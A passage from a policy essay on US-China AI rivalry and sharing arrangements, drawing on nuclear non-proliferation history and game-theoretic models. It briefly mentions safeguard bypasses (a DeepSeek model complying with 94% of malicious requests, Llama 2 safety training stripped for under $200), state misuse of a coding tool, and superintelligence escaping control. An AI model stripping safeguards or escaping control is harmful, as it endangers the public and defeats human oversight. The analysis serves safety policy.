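Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies should withhold compute from China and try to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company thinks the countries that build the strongest AI will shape the rules for everyone. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI may let them do without those people. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a large scale. On this view, a joint laboratory could give a repressive government the technology to replace the people it now relies on.

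The military argument is similar. Anthropic says that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If a Chinese laboratory had been the first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could have used it to find flaws in American infrastructure before anyone fixed them.

Anthropic also thinks a large lead would be safer, because in a close race companies test less and governments hesitate to regulate. According to the paper, Chinese safety practice is also weaker. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. In American government tests using a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

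To give the United States the lead, Anthropic wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, block China's access to American chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chip-making equipment. It also wants action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead.

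Some of this is persuasive. An American government that believed even half of the paper's claims about repression would have a strong moral reason not to give China equal control, and Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the idea that a bigger lead leaves more room for caution. But a lead over China would not stop American companies from racing one another. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict. And the paper offers little reason for China to accept second place, beyond the hope that a stronger America could persuade it to cooperate.

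### How a race for dominance could lead to war

Katzke and Futerman start from the assumption that the first superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, which makes a race look necessary. If so, they argue, China must see an American project as a threat to its survival, because the project might make China's nuclear weapons useless. China could decide that a limited attack on American data centres, perhaps a cyberattack, was less dangerous than waiting.

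They see three ways for the United States to race without this risk. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might keep its progress secret, but a project that large would be hard to hide. Or China might believe it could still win, which requires a race so close that it leaves no time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem. If China can steal the model, the United States loses its lead, and if the model is too secure to steal, China has more reason to attack.

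They describe two further dangers. An AI that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own government, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

In another of their examples, whether the United States builds superintelligence depends on what China would do. The United States sees a 10% chance that its superintelligence will escape control and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, but it would prefer to wait if China would hold back too.

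The warning about war has some historical support. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. In both cases the attackers were stronger than their target, which had no nuclear weapons. China would risk far more by attacking the United States. The argument is also weaker if AI improves gradually. Anthropic itself writes that the competition has no finish line. A lead that never becomes decisive is less likely to start a war, though it also gives countries less reason to race.

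Katzke and Futerman propose that both countries refrain from building superintelligence, not that they form a joint laboratory. They think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. Goldstein and Salib think that the most useful models are also the most dangerous. Mythos Preview is as useful to attackers as to defenders, which suggests that Goldstein and Salib are right about current models. A limit on the size of training runs might still separate useful models from dangerous ones, but only if size remains a good predictor of danger.

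### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The two governments have not come close to either plan. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They held a first exchange on AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

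President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington later that month. The White House announced a channel for each government to alert the other to serious incidents, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits but do not mention dividing the benefits.

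The next session was due in November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed the session's likely topics: a common scale for grading risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a larger role for other countries. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The same day the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said officials had held technical discussions but had nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

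It is unclear whether the November session took place. On 24 November, an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as due that month.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer, saying that Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so a wider rule would be progress, though neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

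None of these published outcomes gives either country a share of the other's AI profits, models or decisions. American policy was moving away from an equal split of compute. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in foreign data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to develop its own.

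### China's proposals for shared AI institutions

China has made its own offers, mostly to the world at large. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. In July 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping poorer countries build their AI skills and infrastructure.

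A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He spoke three days after the Trump administration published a plan to promote exports of American AI. China left the organisation's details to later talks with countries that wanted to join.

These proposals appeal to the fear of dependence, which money does not remove. They are also useful to China, which has less of a lead to share and would gain influence as the host. By Justen's definition they are mostly benefit-sharing, since they offer training, infrastructure and a place to discuss rules. The United States has the most to share but is unlikely to join. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the country opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump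 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Chinese companies have given other countries more independence by releasing model weights than Chinese diplomats have offered through new institutions. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories now seem to be withholding their best models. Li's proposal would not give member countries a vote on whether to release those models.

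## Atoms for Peace and the spread of dangerous technology

A developer that publishes its model weights cannot take them back. Nuclear suppliers have faced a similar problem since the 1950s, because much of what a country needs to run a reactor also helps it build a bomb. They shared the technology anyway, and later did so in return for promises to give up nuclear weapons. Their experience shows what can happen when a leader compensates others with technology instead of money.

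### The nuclear bargain

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries with nuclear technology should share its peaceful uses. His programme, Atoms for Peace, partly reversed the secrecy that had cut Britain off in 1946. Congress relaxed the law the following year, and the United States then supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. In 1957, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to spread technical knowledge and check that recipients did not divert material to weapons.

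Early recipients usually promised to use particular equipment peacefully, but did not have to renounce nuclear weapons altogether. Canada gave India a research reactor on these terms, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. In 1974 India set off a nuclear device containing plutonium from this reactor and called it a peaceful explosion.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper that treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a possible model for AI, describes how the treaty's bargain came about. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of weapons technology. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots, and wanted something in return. The two superpowers began revising their draft in the second half of 1967. Article IV of the final text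 promises "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections.

These members therefore received technology but no say over the weapons of the five recognised nuclear powers, which promised only to negotiate about disarmament.

Not everyone accepts that this was a trade. Dane Swango argued in 2014 that the United States did not commit itself to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and that it also shared technology with some countries that had not joined. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential for persuading other countries to accept the treaty. They cite Rebecca Gibbons, who found in 2020 that the prospect of civilian technology led some states to join, because most major suppliers began to require such commitments after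 India's nuclear test.

About 40 countries have the ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Civilian nuclear help seems to have influenced the decision not to build them in Egypt and Ukraine, among others, though American protection also gave many allies less reason to want a bomb. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave with three months' notice and keep everything it has learned, a weakness that would matter for AI too. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

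### Whether civilian help spread weapons

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that civilian nuclear help made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons, even when the help seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He also found that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. The likely reason is that trained staff and working reactors make a weapons programme cheaper and quicker, which matters most to a government that feels threatened.

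Fuhrmann's evidence comes from more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern in the IAEA's technical assistance, particularly assistance with producing and processing nuclear fuel.

An effect like this can be large in relative terms, and could spread weapons, even if most recipients never start a weapons programme. To take invented numbers, suppose a country has a 0.2% chance each year of starting one, and civilian help triples this to 0.6%. Over 30 years, its chance of starting a programme would rise from about 6% to about 17%, so about five out of six recipients would still never start one.

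Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal, under the title *Correspondence*. There are good reasons to doubt that the link is entirely causal. A government that already wants a bomb has a motive to sign civilian agreements, so its ambition may come before the help. A count of agreements also treats a reactor and a few exchange visits alike. In separate work, Kroenig found that countries that received the most sensitive help, such as bomb designs or plants that make weapons material, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

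In 2017, Nicholas Miller argued that the link between nuclear power programmes and weapons is overstated. A power programme gives a country more technical ability, but it also attracts attention, which makes a secret weapons project easier to detect. It also gives the country more to lose from sanctions, since its reactors may depend on foreign fuel and parts.

Miller's results don't directly contradict Fuhrmann's, because a country can receive training and a research reactor without running a power station. Such a country gains skills without becoming very dependent on foreign suppliers. That combination may also be the most dangerous one for AI. A state whose engineers know how to train advanced models but whose economy doesn't rely on the leader's systems would lose little by breaking an agreement.

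Fuhrmann also found that membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. So receiving nuclear technology and promising not to build weapons seem to have had opposite effects. A leader that shared AI technology without requiring commitments and inspections would repeat the version of the bargain that failed with India.

### Iran's choice between foreign fuel and its own

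Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, while a bomb typically uses about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the percentage by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The early stages take the most work because they remove most of the unwanted uranium. If a plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste, reaching 5% takes about 71% of the work needed to reach 90%, and reaching 60% takes about 98%. A country with a plant for reactor fuel therefore has most of what it needs to make bomb material.

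Iran has tried three ways of getting nuclear fuel, and each leaves it with something different if the deal breaks down.

| Arrangement | Example | Who can stop the supply | What Iran would still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel from abroad | Russia fuels the power reactor at Bushehr and takes back the used fuel | Russia | The reactor and its latest load of fuel |
| A stake in a foreign plant | Eurodif, a French-led enrichment consortium | France | A legal claim |
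| National enrichment | Iran's plant at Natanz | Nobody, short of sabotage or attack | Centrifuges and partly enriched uranium |

Supplied fuel is safer for others, but not completely safe. The United States gave Iran a research reactor in the 1960s. From 1988 to 1992, Iran secretly used fuel pellets irradiated in this reactor to experiment with extracting plutonium, according to a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations.

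In the 1970s, Iran lent about $1 billion towards the Eurodif consortium's uranium enrichment plant and acquired an indirect 10% stake. The partners were to receive enriched uranium, but France kept the technology secret from them. After the 1979 revolution, Iran and France disputed the loan and the deliveries, and Iran never received any enriched uranium. Iranian officials have often cited this when asked why they do not rely on foreign suppliers. The arrangement protected the technology well, but it left Iran with no way to force the consortium to deliver.

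Another consortium, Urenco, shared centrifuge technology among Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. A Pakistani engineer, Abdul Qadeer Khan, worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors and took centrifuge designs home in the 1970s. Pakistan used them for its bomb, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco has since opened a plant in the United States where the centrifuges are sealed "black boxes", so the host country gets the fuel and regulates the plant without learning how to make the machines.

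American governments have repeatedly tried to limit uranium enrichment to the countries that already do it. In 2004, President George W. Bush called on the main nuclear suppliers to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any other country, but they could not agree (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). Barack Obama's administration instead sought commitments from individual countries. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 to forgo both technologies, but Iran says that Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives it a right to enrich.

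In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment to 3.67% and its stockpile to 300 kilograms, and other governments lifted many of their sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began breaking the agreement's limits a year later. Iran had kept its centrifuges, so it could respond to the American withdrawal in a way Britain could not in 1948. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

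Shortly before the bombing, negotiators had considered a regional enrichment consortium but disagreed about where to put the plant. The United States wanted Iran to stop enriching on its own soil, while Iran wanted to continue. Joint ownership could not settle the dispute, because whichever country hosted the plant would hold it if the partnership collapsed.

The same dispute continued in 2026. ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) reported that by June the US-Iran talks had narrowed to enrichment limits, the uranium stockpile, dismantling important sites and snap inspections, but that new attacks had put the talks in doubt. Under a draft framework at the end of October, Iran might send its enriched uranium to a third country. The framework included financial incentives, with China and Russia as guarantors, according to i24NEWS's *Draft US-Iran framework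 outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country* (2026).

Two weeks later, Iran's foreign ministry denied holding any recent nuclear talks and said it did not plan to suspend or reduce enrichment (Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026)). The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has repeated that the uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. On 21 November, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled over the stockpile. Iran may be holding out for a better offer, but it may also be unwilling to trade something it holds for a promise its rival could break.

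### Sharing discoveries with a rival that stops racing

Stafford and Trager use a model to explain why a trailing state might accept technology when it would refuse money. In the model, two states do research, and any discovery by the leading state might be the decisive one, called transformative AI. New technologies sometimes cause failures that harm both states. A state gets all the value of a discovery that only it has, and the two states split the value of a discovery they both have.

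Under the deal, the trailing state stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the trailing state resumes research, they race permanently.

In the main numerical case, research costs 1 in each period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery worth 0.9 a period. Each new discovery by the leading state has a 10% chance of being decisive. The winner then gains 1 in every later period and the other state loses 4. The states value each period 5% less than the one before.

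With these settings, the trailing state never gives up on its own. A discovery the leader already has would bring it 0.45 a period, or 8.55 in total after discounting. One period of research is therefore worth 0.4 × 8.55 = 3.42 on average, even if the state has no hope of winning. The expected loss from that research is only 1.25, including damage from the state's own failures.

The next table shows who would accept the deal. The chances of winning follow from the same settings.

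| Leader's advantage, in discoveries | Trailing state's chance of winning a race | Trailing state accepts? | Leader accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | Yes | No |

The two states reach a deal only when the leader is two discoveries ahead, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. A state one discovery behind would rather keep racing, and a leader three discoveries ahead is too safe to bother sharing. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, they reach no deal at any gap, because the leader no longer fears the race enough to make concessions to avoid it.

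The Goldilocks effect, in which a deal requires a moderate gap between the states, appears when ordinary discoveries are worth neither too little nor too much, provided that discoveries are frequent, each is unlikely to be decisive, and the stakes of winning are high. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a state that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If they are worth too much, there is no gap at which both sides would accept a deal.

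A cash deal can fail where a technology deal works, because the leader has less reason to keep paying as its lead grows. Sharing older discoveries keeps the trailing state close enough to threaten to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. In the model, technology has this advantage over cash when discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is probably far away. In other cases, only cash works.

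Stafford and Trager also tested what happens when one side cannot monitor the other. Some deals survive even if the trailing state can do secret research, because the chance of winning may not justify the cost and the risk that an accident will expose the research. Others survive even if the leader can hide its discoveries, as long as it agrees to hand one over at fixed intervals.

AI discoveries come quickly now, but a decisive one may not be far away, and the deal becomes less attractive to a trailing state as it approaches. The model also leaves out theft, sabotage and third countries. Perhaps most importantly, every discovery in the model is a step towards transformative AI. Nuclear suppliers could provide reactors without enrichment technology, but nobody has found a similar dividing line in general AI models.

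### How help can draw a rival into deploying dangerous AI

Technology that calms one rival might encourage another to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that must decide when to use a dangerous technology. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that harms both. A state with more knowledge can use a given version more safely.

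If enmity is moderate, a trailing state may not deploy the technology at all, because its best version is dangerous and losing would be tolerable. If the leader then helps it catch up, it can deploy at less risk to itself, so it deploys, and the overall risk of disaster rises. High enmity can reverse this effect of helping. A capable trailing state that dreads losing will deploy its most dangerous version while it is behind, and catching up allows it to be more careful.

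So the same help could make a country that is far behind more dangerous but make a desperate close rival less dangerous. China probably resembles the close rival more than any other country does, which is an argument for sharing safety knowledge with it. But Stafford and colleagues do not recommend helping rivals catch up as a general rule. They think reducing enmity is better, because lower enmity never raises the risk in their model.

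The paper also finds that safety research can backfire. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a 22% risk of disaster, neither state deploys unless they draw level, and then both choose a less powerful version. With the paper's settings, the overall chance of disaster is about 4%. If researchers cut the 22% risk to 15%, both states deploy their most powerful versions immediately, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 16%. A larger improvement, such as a cut to 3%, would be safe to share even if everyone deployed.

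The model has only three levels of knowledge, and real governments may not calculate so precisely. But it suggests that, before sharing a safety method with its rival, a leader should consider what the rival would deploy as a result.

### What each form of AI sharing puts at risk

The risks of sharing AI depend heavily on what changes hands.

| What the leader shares | Theft | Misuse | Emergencies and deadlock |
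|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | No technology to steal | The recipient may pay for its own programme | The leader can act alone |
| Monitored access | Users can train a rival model on the answers | The leader can watch for misuse, but may notice late | The leader can correct or withdraw the model |
| Compute | Recipients may resell or divert chips | Recipients can train dangerous models unless someone checks | The leader can quickly stop only the chips it hosts |
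| Votes without weights | Plans may leak | Members cannot run the model themselves | Members may act too slowly or block a needed change |
| Copies of the weights | Every holder becomes a target | Recipients can remove safeguards | Nobody can recall or correct every copy |

Theft is the clearest reason not to share weights. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. A developer can make theft much harder by limiting how fast data leaves its own data centre, but it can't enforce that limit in another country's data centre.

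More holders also mean more chances for a mistake. If each site has a 10% chance a year of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 19% with two sites and 47% with six. A single insider, like Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, could get around many technical protections.

In 2024, the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to attack the security of model weights and concluded that AI companies could not yet withstand attacks by the most capable states. Sharing weights with a limited group has already failed once. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online.

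Safeguards offer little protection once a recipient has the weights. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. A recipient can do the same privately, and the developer has no way to know.

Monitored access does not prevent misuse either, but it gives the developer a chance to respond. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used the company's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and improved its detection methods. Trailing states might object that the same monitoring would let the leader see what their ministries and armies were working on.

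A leader can make access less dangerous without withdrawing it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering narrow models for uses such as health care or logistics, limiting how fast a model runs, or restricting how many copies run at once. A narrow medical model would do little for a state that fears for its security, but it would be much safer than a general model that can also write attack software.

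Sharing compute falls between sharing access to models and sharing their weights. Dennis and colleagues distinguish cloud services that rent out hardware directly from those that provide ready-made tools. Direct access to hardware is both attractive and dangerous because it lets skilled users design new kinds of AI. Justen suggests that special hardware might one day allow only training runs below a certain size, or only the use of existing models. A recipient would have to trust that this hardware did not also contain an off-switch.

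A country compensated in cash could spend the money on chips. At a hypothetical price of $50,000 per chip, including its share of a data centre, $10 billion would buy 200,000. Export controls might stop the country from buying the best chips, but it could still spend the money on domestic factories, engineers or smuggling. Justen adds that a generous offer might reveal to other governments how important the leader thinks AI is, and so prompt them to start racing. Paying only for verified work, as the ozone treaty's fund does, would reduce the risk that the money is spent on AI, but not the risk that the offer prompts others to race.

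Giving other governments votes on how the leader's models are used carries less risk of proliferation than giving them the weights, but voting can be slow. If the leader discovers that its main model is helping strangers make a biological weapon, it should be able to switch off that function at once and explain the decision afterward. Waiting for other governments to approve the shutdown could be disastrous.

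The simplest solution is to let the operator stop a model unilaterally but require approval to restart it. But a sudden stop might also shut down hospital systems, and a leader could invent an emergency to punish a partner. An agreement could limit an emergency stop to a few days unless the other members extended it.

### The dangers of leaving a rival out

Refusing to share a dangerous technology is not necessarily safer than sharing it. In 1957, the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb and technical help. It cancelled the promise in June 1959 and withdrew its experts the following year. The earlier help had probably sped up China's programme, but China continued alone and in 1964 tested a bomb codenamed 596, after the year and month of the cancellation.

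A rival that builds alone may also take more risks. After the McMahon Act cut it off from American experience with large reactors, Britain built two of its own at Windscale, in north-west England, to make plutonium. By 1957 the government also wanted tritium for thermonuclear weapons, partly to show Washington that Britain deserved renewed cooperation. Engineers altered the fuel to increase production, which reduced the safety margin. That October, one reactor caught fire and burned for days, spreading radioactive iodine over nearby farmland. The authorities banned milk sales across about 500 square kilometres.

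American help might not have prevented the fire, since Britain chose the schedule and the altered fuel. But exclusion contributed to its inexperience and its hurry. An excluded AI developer might similarly repeat mistakes that the leader had already made and corrected. In Stafford and Trager's model, a trailing state that receives a tested technology avoids the failures that the leader suffered while developing it.

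The leader itself may be the reckless one. Suppose its experts would miss a dangerous flaw in a new model 10% of the time. If a second government's equally accurate experts must also approve the model, and the two groups' mistakes are independent, only 1% of flawed models get through. But if each group also wrongly rejects 10% of safe models, together they reject 19%. Many people would accept that trade for a superintelligence but not for a translation program. The benefit shrinks if both groups rely on the same tests or the second government rejects models just to slow the leader down.

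### A right to block without a copy

A state can have the power to stop a dangerous technology without the ability to build or use it. From 1959 to 1963, American Thor nuclear missiles stood at bases in England. Launching one required two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American. Britain could therefore physically block any Thor launch, a power it had never had over the first atomic bombs. The United States kept control of the warheads, and Britain had no power over American missiles elsewhere.

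An AI agreement could similarly give each founder of a joint project part of a key, or let a rival outside the project send inspectors and have a say over large training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement of the second kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence.

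One proposed agreement would ban training AI models with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used roughly four times the upper limit. The United States and China would be the first members of a council governing the agreement, and inspectors would locate AI chips and check how their owners used them.

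Neither country would have to give the other its model weights, and inspectors could test a model inside its owner's data centre without taking a copy. But Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up America's lead. They also propose restricting some research into better algorithms, which would be harder to inspect than a data centre.

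If the two governments could not agree to raise the limit, the ban on larger runs would remain in force, so deadlock would favour safety. Deadlock would be more dangerous if the limit needed to fall. Suppose better algorithms make training twice as efficient every year. After four years, a run at the legal limit would achieve as much as one 16 times larger does today, and a government that wanted a stricter limit would need its rival's consent. If the limit instead halved every year unless both governments agreed otherwise, either could keep the agreement as strict as it was at the start by refusing to change the schedule.
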